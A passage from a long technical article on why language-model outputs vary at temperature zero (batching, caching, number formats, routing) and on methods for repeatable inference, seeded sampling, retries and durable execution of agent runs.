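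The top token changes only if the swing is larger than the gap between the top two scores. In the small model's FP16 test, all 62 changes occurred in the 4.3% of steps where that gap was less than 0.05. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed the token in 0.3–1.3% of steps across five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 12% of replacements came from outside the top eight.

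As with sampling, a small chance of a change at each step adds up over a long answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed tokens in 0.48% of steps on MATH-500. At that rate, about 38% of 200-token answers would contain no change, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-token answers would.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors also accumulate as the model generates text. Chu and colleagues found no sign of this when they tracked the intermediate results the model stores for each token. The numerical differences between runs stayed level until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. Long answers therefore seem more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties, not because each near-tie becomes easier to flip.

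### Shifts in token probabilities

Most studies look for changes in the text, so they miss probability shifts too small to change a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran every configuration 50 times, batching each test question with randomly chosen questions. At each step, they compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, until the answers diverged.

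About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. These figures overstate the models' stability, because most of the ten tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The softmax function explains this pattern. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their scores is g, the leading token has probability:

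p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

A small change Δg in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)Δg. A change of 0.1 in the gap therefore moves p by about 0.025 when p is 0.5, but by only about 0.001 when p is 0.99. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves shifted by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. The pattern was also much the same across all four models, all four accelerators, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Differences in how often models' answers change may therefore come mainly from the number of close choices between tokens and the length of the output. If so, the token probabilities from a single run could indicate how likely an answer is to change.

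These shifts also affect sampling at higher temperatures, even with a fixed seed. If the order lookup occupies the interval from 0 to 0.500 in one run and from 0 to 0.525 in the next, a random number of 0.51 selects a different token in each run. This is one reason providers can offer only a best-effort seed.

### One prompt, 1,000 runs

Thinking Machines Lab showed how these small shifts affect whole answers. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore have matched less than 8% of the time.

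All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, eight answers gave the birthplace as "New York City" and the other 992 gave it as "Queens, New York". Since those 992 were still identical, most of the variety arose later. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers matched, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the differences.

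The split at token 103 also shows why agreement at temperature zero is a poor measure of a model's confidence. Rounding could change which of the two continuations ranked higher only if their scores were very close, so sampling at temperature 1 would probably have produced both often. Greedy decoding still chose the same one 99.2% of the time because the order of addition usually favoured it.

Hosted models vary too, though by different amounts. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three models for exercise plans for six patients, 20 times per patient, at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 produced 120 distinct texts in 120 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. These counts may be too high because Lee used Claude to extract the plan from every response before comparing the plans, and the extraction could have introduced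 differences. The models' average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 out of 1, so much of the variation was in wording.

### Number formats and hardware

A retry may also reach a different type of machine. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of this with two GPU types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran four models with greedy decoding on all 12 combinations and repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, were:

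| Measure across the 12 set-ups | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 problems with differing answers | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference, MATH-500 | Token 65 | Token 395 | Token 1,826 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH-500 | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |

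Yuan and colleagues summarise the BF16 results on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the extremes were further apart. With 12 set-ups, a standard deviation of 9.2 points means the best and worst accuracy differed by at least 17 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the text of nearly every answer differed, yet accuracy varied by only about one point. Evidently, most of the differing texts led to the same result, or their gains and losses cancelled out.

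Reasoning models varied more than models that answer directly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers directly, the corresponding BF16 figures on AIME'24 were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two tokens often had very similar probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The gap between the two words' scores had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost nothing.

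The studies disagree about whether larger batches are less stable, but they measured different things. Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware while holding the batch size constant, and found that token probabilities varied more when that batch size was smaller. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch and found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch size with a single request and found that batch size had almost no effect on the size of the shifts. None of these results supports a rule that a busy server is less repeatable than a quiet one.

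Changing the number format can alter most answers even when nothing else changes. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49–100% of prompts gave different outputs.

### Caches, experts and silent changes

Most of an agent's request repeats the previous one, so servers often save work by storing the intermediate results for text they have already processed, which is called prefix caching. Reusing these results could change the answer, although in principle it should not. The server may have calculated them one token at a time while generating an earlier reply, whereas a fresh calculation processes many tokens together and may add the numbers in a different order.

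In *Same Request, Different Answer*, switching on prefix caching changed what happened in 36–91% of agent tasks, depending on the model, the number format and the server software. The server handled one request at a time, so other users' requests could not have caused this. The first difference usually appeared by the fourth of about ten requests. For one model, storing the weights in four bits instead of 16 raised the share of affected tasks from 37% to 83%, mainly because the server used different arithmetic for the compressed weights.

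When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the answers repeated exactly. So the answer depended on both the request and the contents of the cache, which callers usually cannot control. The first attempt can also fill the cache that the retry reads, so the retry may get a different answer to an identical request.

At many layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny shift can send the token to a different one, which may change the later scores more than rounding alone would. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that standard routers changed their selections in response to small, meaningless noise, and that some layers were much more sensitive than others. Hydari and Iqbal also list the load on the experts as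 a source of variation. For instance, if a server limits how many tokens an expert may process at once, other users' tokens can affect which experts are available.

However, routing does not have to add randomness of its own. When Thinking Machines Lab made the kernels batch-invariant for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, all 1,000 of its answers matched. Routing could at most have amplified the numerical differences in that test.

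Providers can also change the system without telling customers, by moving requests to other GPUs, updating the server software or replacing the model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a kernel that gives identical results on every run may give different ones on another GPU or software version. Unlike a change in load, such a change may be permanent, so a prompt that gave the same answer for weeks may start giving another. Fu and colleagues cite research that compares outputs over repeated queries to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise model. A single changed answer is not enough to show a substitution, since batching or caching could also have changed it.

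### What a retry at temperature zero can change

With greedy decoding, an answer is a fixed function of the context and the conditions on the server:

Y = f(context, C)

Here C stands for the batch, the cache, the hardware and the software, including the model itself. It replaces the random state R in the earlier formula for sampling. A retry is an exact repeat if C stays the same, but the caller usually cannot ensure this. The retry is not an independent draw either, because C does not vary like a series of random numbers. Two attempts a second apart may run under similar load, and the first may have changed the cache for the second.

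Mistakes are therefore likely, but not certain, to recur. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, a four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 grade-school mathematics problems both with and without cached results. The text differed for 45.4% of the problems, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. The model solved 453 problems without the cache. With it, the model solved nine of the 47 it had missed and missed three it had solved, for a total of 459.

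Suppose a program had used these two answers as a first attempt and a retry, with a perfect check to decide when to retry. The retry would also have failed on 38 of the 47 problems that the first attempt got wrong, so the program would have solved 462 problems in all, or 92.4%. Two independent attempts, each with a 90.6% chance of solving any problem, would have solved 99.1%. Part of this gap arises because some problems are harder than others, which also limits retries at higher temperatures.

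Raising the temperature does not guarantee a different attempt, because some models behave consistently and often repeat their mistakes even when the program samples. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four agents 200 questions that required looking up documents, and ran each question ten times at temperature 0.7. Over the ten runs, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it followed at most two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama.

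At temperature zero, rounding can change the model's choice only when the top options have nearly equal scores. If a wrong tool scores far above the alternatives, the model will choose it again in any batch, so resending the same request is least useful for these errors.

An agent's chosen action also still needs to be stored at temperature zero. In the Denver example, the two flights could easily have similar scores. The agent would probably choose flight A again after the lost reply, but a change in the server's load could still lead it to book flight B as well.

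## How inference can be made repeatable, and at what cost

Much of the variation at temperature zero arises because inference software picks a fast order of addition for each batch. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order in advance, as Thinking Machines Lab did to get 1,000 identical answers to its prompt. A fixed order usually makes the server slower, and much of the recent work in this area is on reducing the slowdown.

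### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Most of a language model's operations treat each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines Lab had to keep the order of addition constant in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation keeps the numbers passed between layers in a steady range. A common form, RMSNorm, divides each number in a token's list by the square root of the mean of their squares, so it needs one sum per token. The GPU usually gives each token's sum to one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several tokens, and the order within each sum stays the same. When there are fewer tokens than cores, an ordinary kernel may split each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition, but a batch-invariant kernel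 can leave the spare cores idle. This adds little time, because a small batch runs quickly anyway.

In matrix multiplication, every entry in the result is a sum of products. The kernel divides the result into tiles, and one core computes all the sums in a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 result divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. In such cases, ordinary libraries split the sums or switch to a different hardware instruction. Thinking Machines Lab instead compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's standard library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown with the same kernels. On a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, peak speed fell by 63%, from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second.

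Attention is harder to make repeatable because it sums over the tokens of the text, which the server may process in different portions. For each token, the model computes a weighted sum of stored results for that token and all earlier ones. The server may process a whole prompt at once, or process one new token and read the earlier tokens' results from its cache. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, three for the first group and two for the second, but all 128 tokens together need only four. Thinking Machines Lab avoids this difference by putting the new tokens' results into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always works on one continuous list.

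While the model generates text, each request has only one new token per step, so a long text would leave most cores idle unless the kernel split the sum. Kernels commonly divide the text evenly into a chosen number of pieces. If that number is always four, each piece covers 250 tokens when the model generates token 1,000, but 300 if the server later processes the same text as part of a 1,200-token prompt. The boundaries move from 250, 500 and 750 to 300, 600 and 900, so the result for token 1,000 can change even though the number of pieces has not.

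Thinking Machines Lab therefore fixes the size of each piece. With pieces of 256 tokens, the boundaries fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and a longer text only adds pieces at the end.

The server must respect these boundaries when it divides long prompts into chunks. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a maximum chunk of 8,192 tokens. Its inference server, SGLang, would normally fill the first chunk with all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. If the fixed piece size is 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk. One of SGLang's attention kernels avoids the problem by not splitting the sum at all, but this can slow generation from long texts.

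### How much slower batch-invariant inference is

Thinking Machines Lab built its first version on vLLM, another open-source inference server. A test that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels took 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones. Improvements to the attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 61.5% longer than with ordinary kernels. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang. The two tests used very different workloads, so the results can't be used to tell how much of the improvement came from better software.

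Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, published newer measurements in November 2026, including some for larger models that run across several GPUs:

| Software and source | Test | Cost relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 61.5% more time |
| SGLang, LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on one H200, 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each of input and output | 24–46% more time, 34.35% on average |
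| SGLang, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, 4,096 requests | 24–36% lower throughput |
| SGLang, Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, requests arriving over time | 39–49% higher median latency |
| SGLang, Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM, Xin and colleagues | The same two models on four H100s | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |

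The highest ratios in the last two rows include time that requests spent waiting. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates up to the ordinary server's maximum, so a slower server's queue kept growing.

The paper's own system, Detent, slowed inference much less, with latency 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary level on the large models. It relies on many fast kernels already being batch-invariant. Answers still vary on ordinary servers because the server chooses a kernel, or a kernel's settings, according to batch size. Detent finds the smallest set of values in this selection that must stay constant, then tunes them for the expected traffic.

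Xin and colleagues checked whether this affected accuracy by running the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K at three levels of load. With ordinary SGLang, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed with load for 790 problems, and its final answer changed for 33. Detent's text did not change with load as long as its settings stayed the same, and its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of SGLang's deterministic mode. But Detent can be slow when its settings don't suit the traffic. With settings tuned for chat, it took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as with settings tuned for those documents. Switching settings can also change the answers.

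Kernel developers can also reduce the slowdown from making inference repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes two attention kernels used to generate text. They add numbers in the same order but use the GPU's cores differently, so the server can choose the faster one without changing the answer. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible.

### What vLLM and SGLang guarantee

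The vLLM server's repeatable mode was still in beta in late November 2026, according to its guide, *Batch Invariance*. It runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, on three generations of AMD's Instinct accelerators, and on Intel GPUs that support Triton, a language for writing kernels. The developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and many versions of Qwen and Llama.

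When a model is spread across several GPUs, the GPUs must add their partial results together. vLLM fixes the order of these additions, but it does not yet support data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, because the method of addition could then change with the batch size. All the models on the tested list meet the 16-byte requirement.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang more broadly. They checked whether the scores for every possible next token stayed identical, bit for bit, when they changed the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, whether cached text was used, or whether the server had generated the text or received it as a prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's scores matched in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's scores also matched in all of them with one kernel, but with the other they matched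 in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated text and the same text supplied as a prompt.

With Gemma3-4B, both servers had mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM matched in at most 242 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 comparisons between different chunk sizes. Gemma3-4B is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Some of the model's layers attend only to a recent window of text, and whether one attention kernel applies that window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch. Applying the window also affects how the kernel groups its sums, so another user's long prompt can change the result.

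Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server with a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and caching do not affect the scores. It passed every comparison on seven models, but so far it runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. The proof covers repeatability, not correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would also be deterministic.

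These guarantees apply to one fixed installation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model all stayed the same. Minor firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%. An operator who wants to repeat an answer next year has to keep the same software and type of hardware as well as the model.

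### Keeping the batch the same size

Operators can also get repeatable answers from ordinary kernels by controlling the batch size. Most of these kernels give a request the same result in any position, provided the batch size doesn't change. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property by processing each prompt separately, so that other prompts cannot affect it, and by padding the batch to a constant size with dummy entries during text generation. If the maximum is 32 requests and only 20 are active, the GPU also processes 12 dummies, and the server discards their results.

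For a batch of 32 real requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. *BlockLock* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports 5.4–6.9% higher latency than ordinary vLLM in batches of four, while vLLM's own repeatable mode more than doubled it. Padding adds more overhead when traffic is light, because a nearly idle server would mostly process dummy entries.

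### Checking tokens after generating them

Batch-invariant kernels slow every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. With 11 simultaneous requests, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second in SGLang's ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, reached 911 by generating text normally and then checking only the request that needed it:

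1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, so the first token is repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in ordinary batches, but does not yet release them to the user.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in a pass of constant size, with a fixed order of addition. This costs much less per token than generating them, because the model can process tokens it already has in parallel.
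4. If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next token from the checking pass, discards the rest and resumes from there.

The server also replaces the cached results from ordinary generation with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small numerical differences in the cache could affect later tokens even when every earlier token matched. Each check adds at least one token to the answer, so the process always moves forward.

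Checking more tokens at a time makes each check more efficient but wastes more work when a token differs. The server regenerated 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. In bulk-processing tests where every output had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

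Xin and colleagues later compared their own version of LLM-42 with Detent on requests arriving over time. LLM-42's median latency was 15–20% higher than Detent's, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests repeatable and Detent made all of them repeatable. On long scientific articles processed in bulk, LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput than Detent when no more than 20% of requests needed repeatable answers.

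LLM-42 also cannot reuse cached text between turns, because it adds numbers in a different order when processing prompts than when generating answers. An agent sends much the same text at every step, so the server would have to process that text again each time.

Chu and colleagues reduce checking by limiting it to steps where the top two scores are close. Fewer than 2.4 repairs per answer would be enough on every model they tested if the server could repair only the tokens that differ. But it can't identify those tokens in advance, so it has to check many steps that turn out to be correct. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty note that the method checks 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B, although batching changed the token in only 0.3–1.3% of steps across the five models Chu and colleagues tested.

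### Higher precision

More precise arithmetic reduces rounding differences, so fewer nearly tied tokens change order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three number formats on the same GPU, running Qwen2.5-0.5B on single texts and in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token 320 times in 32,640 steps with BF16, 45 times with FP16 and never with FP32. The smallest shifts they observed were eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios exactly match the differences in precision between the formats.

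FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation of 16-bit formats. In Yuan and colleagues' tests across hardware set-ups, it made changes in the output rare but did not eliminate them. Their LayerCast method saves part of the extra memory by storing the weights in a 16-bit format and converting them to FP32 to compute.

### Training the model to make fewer close choices

Developers could also train a model to separate its top two scores, which would leave fewer near-ties for rounding to change. In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

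loss = cross-entropy + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts the training text. The model's top two token scores are z₁ and z₂, m is the desired gap between them, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the gap is at least m. It applies to the two highest-scoring tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version was meant to raise the correct token above its strongest competitor, but it often created new near-ties by raising a low-ranked token almost to the top score.

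To choose m, they measured how much batching changed the gap, took a value that only one change in a thousand exceeded, and doubled it. They reasoned that the top score might fall by that amount while the runner-up rose by the same amount. The gap already reflects both movements, so doubling is stricter than this argument requires. Of the five targets they tried on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the doubled value still removed the most close choices relative to the loss in prediction quality.

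They then trained an instruction-following version of the model on GSM8K, with and without the penalty:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps where batching changed the token | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that differed between single and batched runs | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Problems solved | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before, because training does not affect the size of the rounding differences. The method therefore makes changes less frequent but cannot guarantee repeatability, and here it reduced accuracy by nearly three percentage points. The benefit also disappeared on programming tasks. They trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters, and two of the first six did not improve as predicted, so the method's value for the much larger models behind most agents is unknown.

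### Repeating a random draw with a seed

Repeatable arithmetic fixes the token scores, but at temperatures above zero the decoder also uses random numbers. To repeat a sampled answer, the server must reproduce both. In an ordinary server, the random numbers that a request receives can depend on its place in the batch. LMSYS solved this in SGLang by calculating them from the request's seed with a hash function. The server turns each of these numbers, uᵢ, into an amount of noise for token i and picks the token with the highest total:

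zᵢ / T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

This procedure, known as the Gumbel-max method, selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax assigns to it. In the refund example, the scores for a lookup, an escalation and a denial were 2.0, 1.9 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the hash function gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are then about 1.81, 2.57 and 0.37, so the agent escalates the case. The same seed always gives the same noise and so the same choice, while another seed may lead to the lookup.

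Xin and colleagues generated 512 seeded answers at temperature 1 with each of three models, and all of them repeated exactly in other batches and with different amounts of cached text. SGLang's seeded answers repeated when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests where another request used greedy decoding or top-p. Even in deterministic mode, one customer's settings can therefore change the answer another customer gets from the same seed.

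### What hosted services offer

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot use these methods, because the provider controls the server. OpenAI offered a seed setting, now deprecated, but promised only that outputs would mostly match. Each reply came with a fingerprint that could show that OpenAI had changed the server's configuration, but customers could not use it to request the old configuration.

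Callers often have less control over sampling with newer models. Anthropic's API rejects non-default temperatures for Claude models since Opus 4.7, although OpenRouter, an intermediary, describes the setting as ignored. OpenAI's reasoning models generally reject non-default temperatures too. Callers of these models cannot request greedy decoding, so they have to treat every call as a new draw.

The speed penalty is one likely reason that providers do not offer exact repeatability. They would also have to keep old hardware and software available for customers who wanted to repeat old answers. A few systems specialise in repeatable inference. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one whose custom kernels always add numbers in the same order and run at 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. Otherwise, a customer can run an open-weight model in vLLM's or SGLang's repeatable mode, or store each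 answer when it arrives.

### The case against determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) argues that exact repeatability is the wrong goal, because a language model defines a distribution of answers and a single answer reveals little about it. A model that behaves well in one greedy run may still occasionally produce dangerous answers, or fail when a user rephrases the request. Some methods also depend on variety. Self-consistency, for example, samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, which achieves nothing if the solutions are identical. The paper adds that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

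They would prefer a system whose range of answers stays stable, even if individual answers differ. For many applications, answers may only need to keep the same meaning.

Most of these arguments apply to relying on one greedy answer, not to repeatable arithmetic. A tester can run a repeatable model with many seeds. If 2% of a model's answers are dangerous, 100 seeded runs have an 87% chance of including at least one. The tester can then reproduce that answer exactly from its seed and test whether a change to the prompt prevents it. Self-consistency also works with a repeatable model, as long as each solution uses a different seed.

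Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation in the arithmetic, and they want differences between answers to reflect the model's uncertainty, not numerical noise. Repeatable arithmetic helps because it leaves sampling as the only source of variation. They also accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits. Their point about attackers is harder to answer when decoding is greedy or the attacker can choose the seed. An operator can reduce that risk by choosing a new seed for each request and recording it privately.

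### Retrying a repeatable call

With repeatable arithmetic and a fixed seed, a model call behaves like a deterministic service. If the reply is lost, the program can send the same request again and receive the same answer. In the Denver example, the model would choose flight A both times, as long as the program did not add the timeout to the context. The program would still need an idempotency key to avoid reserving two seats on that flight.

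Repeatability also makes an unchanged retry useless when the answer is bad. If a draw has a 30% chance of passing a check, five calls with the same input and seed still have only a 30% chance of producing a passing answer, compared with 83% for five independent draws. Similarly, an answer that reached the token cap will reach it again. If a call timed out, repeating it helps only if the server runs faster the next time.

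Automatic retries can easily cause this problem, because a client library that resends a request word for word also resends its seed. To get a different answer, the program has to change the seed or the input. It could reuse the seed when a reply is lost, and calculate a new one from the task's ID and the attempt number when an answer fails a check. The attempts would then differ, but a developer could still reproduce each one.

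## Replaying and debugging an agent run

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot regenerate an earlier answer, even with the original request and seed. A developer trying to find out why an agent failed therefore depends on what the program recorded during the run. Replay runs the agent's program again with the recorded model and tool outputs in place of new calls, so the developer can see what happened in that run. Re-execution runs the agent again with new calls, and the developer can learn how the agent tends to behave by repeating it enough times.

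Replaying the Denver run that booked two flights reproduces the choice of flight A, the timeout and the choice of flight B every time, so the developer can examine each step. But a replay cannot show how often the agent makes this mistake. The developer can estimate that by re-executing the task many times, though the failure may not recur. If the agent double-books in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 new runs will include no double booking.

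Some software uses the word "replay" for re-execution. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as a graph of steps, lets a developer rerun an agent from a saved checkpoint. LangChain's *Use time-travel* calls this replay. Steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results, but later model calls and requests run again and may return something different. A developer who expects to see the original failure may instead see the run succeed and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

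### Durable execution

Replay is also a way to recover from crashes. In durable execution, a system stores the result of every completed step so that a new process can continue where the old one stopped. Suppose the Denver agent runs on such a system and crashes just after the model chooses a flight:

1. The program calls the model, which requests a flight search. The system writes the model's output to a log that survives a crash.
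2. The program runs the search, and the system logs the list of flights.
3. The program calls the model again. The system logs its choice of flight A, and then the process crashes.
4. A new process starts the program from the beginning. At the first model call, the system returns the logged output without contacting the model. It does the same for the search and for the choice of flight.
5. The log contains no result for the reservation, so the program sends that request to the airline.

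The recovered agent books flight A because it reads the earlier choice from the log instead of drawing a new one.

Temporal works this way. It reruns the coordinating code after a crash, but completed activities (its term for the logged operations) do not run again, as Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains. Temporal lists an LLM call among the operations whose results a program should store and reuse. Conductor follows a stored list of tasks instead of rerunning code. Completed tasks keep their outputs, and only the failed task runs again. Agents usually run in a loop, though, and if a task failure causes the whole loop to fail, retrying the loop in Conductor starts again from the first iteration, so the model draws a new answer at every step.

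ZenML's *A durable agent* demonstrates the benefit with an agent built to crash between two turns. On the second run, the first turn's model and tool results load from storage almost instantly and at no cost, and only the second turn calls the model.

When a system reruns the coordinating code, that code must make the same decisions from the same logged results. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reading the clock, branching at random or changing the order of a loop can make the restarted program take a path that the log does not cover. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) noted in *Durable AI Loops* that their durable execution system, Restate, needed extra code to support parallel tool calls, because replaying those calls was not deterministic.

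Apache Airflow, another workflow system, checks for such differences by storing a fingerprint of the request alongside each model or tool result, according to Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Apache Airflow*. If the request has changed when the agent retries, Airflow makes a new call instead of returning the old result.

Replaying an accurate log can also make a retry repeat the original failure. Apache Airflow lists a bug fix for agents that replayed the same failing tool call on every attempt, so retrying changed nothing, as with perfectly repeatable inference. A system should record a temporary failure for later study but not return it as the step's final result.

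### When a result exists but is not yet in the log

A model always produces an answer shortly before the system logs it. Temporal records nothing about an activity's outcome until the activity returns or fails, so if the worker crashes before reporting the model's answer, the answer never enters the history. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, Temporal does not detect the loss directly. Like Conductor, it therefore reruns the step after a time limit, which samples a new answer from the model.

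Temporal guarantees that a workflow will observe an activity as completed exactly once, although the activity may run several times. If the activity is a model call, only one answer enters the history, but it may not be the first answer the model generated.

The lost answer does little harm if nothing has used it. But if the program streams the answer to the traveller's screen as the model generates it, the traveller may read a recommendation for flight A, and the recovered agent may then book flight B. Airflow avoids this by not supporting streaming in its durable mode.

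If a single activity contains both the model call and the reservation, retrying it could book a second flight, as in the example of the two flights to Denver. Temporal recommends dividing work into smaller activities so that less of it repeats, though this makes the history longer. If choosing the flight is a separate activity, the choice is in the log before the reservation begins.

Splitting activities does not remove the interval between an outside system acting and the worker recording the result. Jarmak says this interval cannot be closed, because a worker can always crash during it. Caching answers in the worker, as Conductor suggests, shortens the interval, but the worker may still crash before writing to the cache. The safest rule for model calls is to let nothing use an answer until it is in the log, because an answer lost before then cannot conflict with anything the agent has done.

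### What a useful record contains

The log that a system needs for recovery may be of little use for debugging. Airflow deletes its stored results when the task succeeds, so they cannot help a developer investigate an agent that finished normally but booked the wrong flight. Conductor has an option to save space by discarding older iterations of a loop. A developer who wants to explain a run later needs a more lasting record:

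| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact context for each model call | It includes retrieved documents, memory and the current time, which may differ if the program rebuilds them later |
| The complete output and the reason generation stopped | A truncated answer can look like a bad decision |
| Tool calls, their results and the time of each event | They show whether an action took effect before a failure |
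| The model version and provider | The same model name may later refer to a different model |
| Settings such as temperature, seed and token cap | They define the distribution from which the answer came |
| Every failed attempt and the reason for rejecting it | The accepted answer may be unusual among those the model generated |
| The version of the program, prompt and tool descriptions | They determine which parts of the recording a later change affects |

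Failed attempts are easy to lose. Conductor records the prompt, error, retry count and timing for each failed attempt, but it doesn't record these details for retries made inside a client library.

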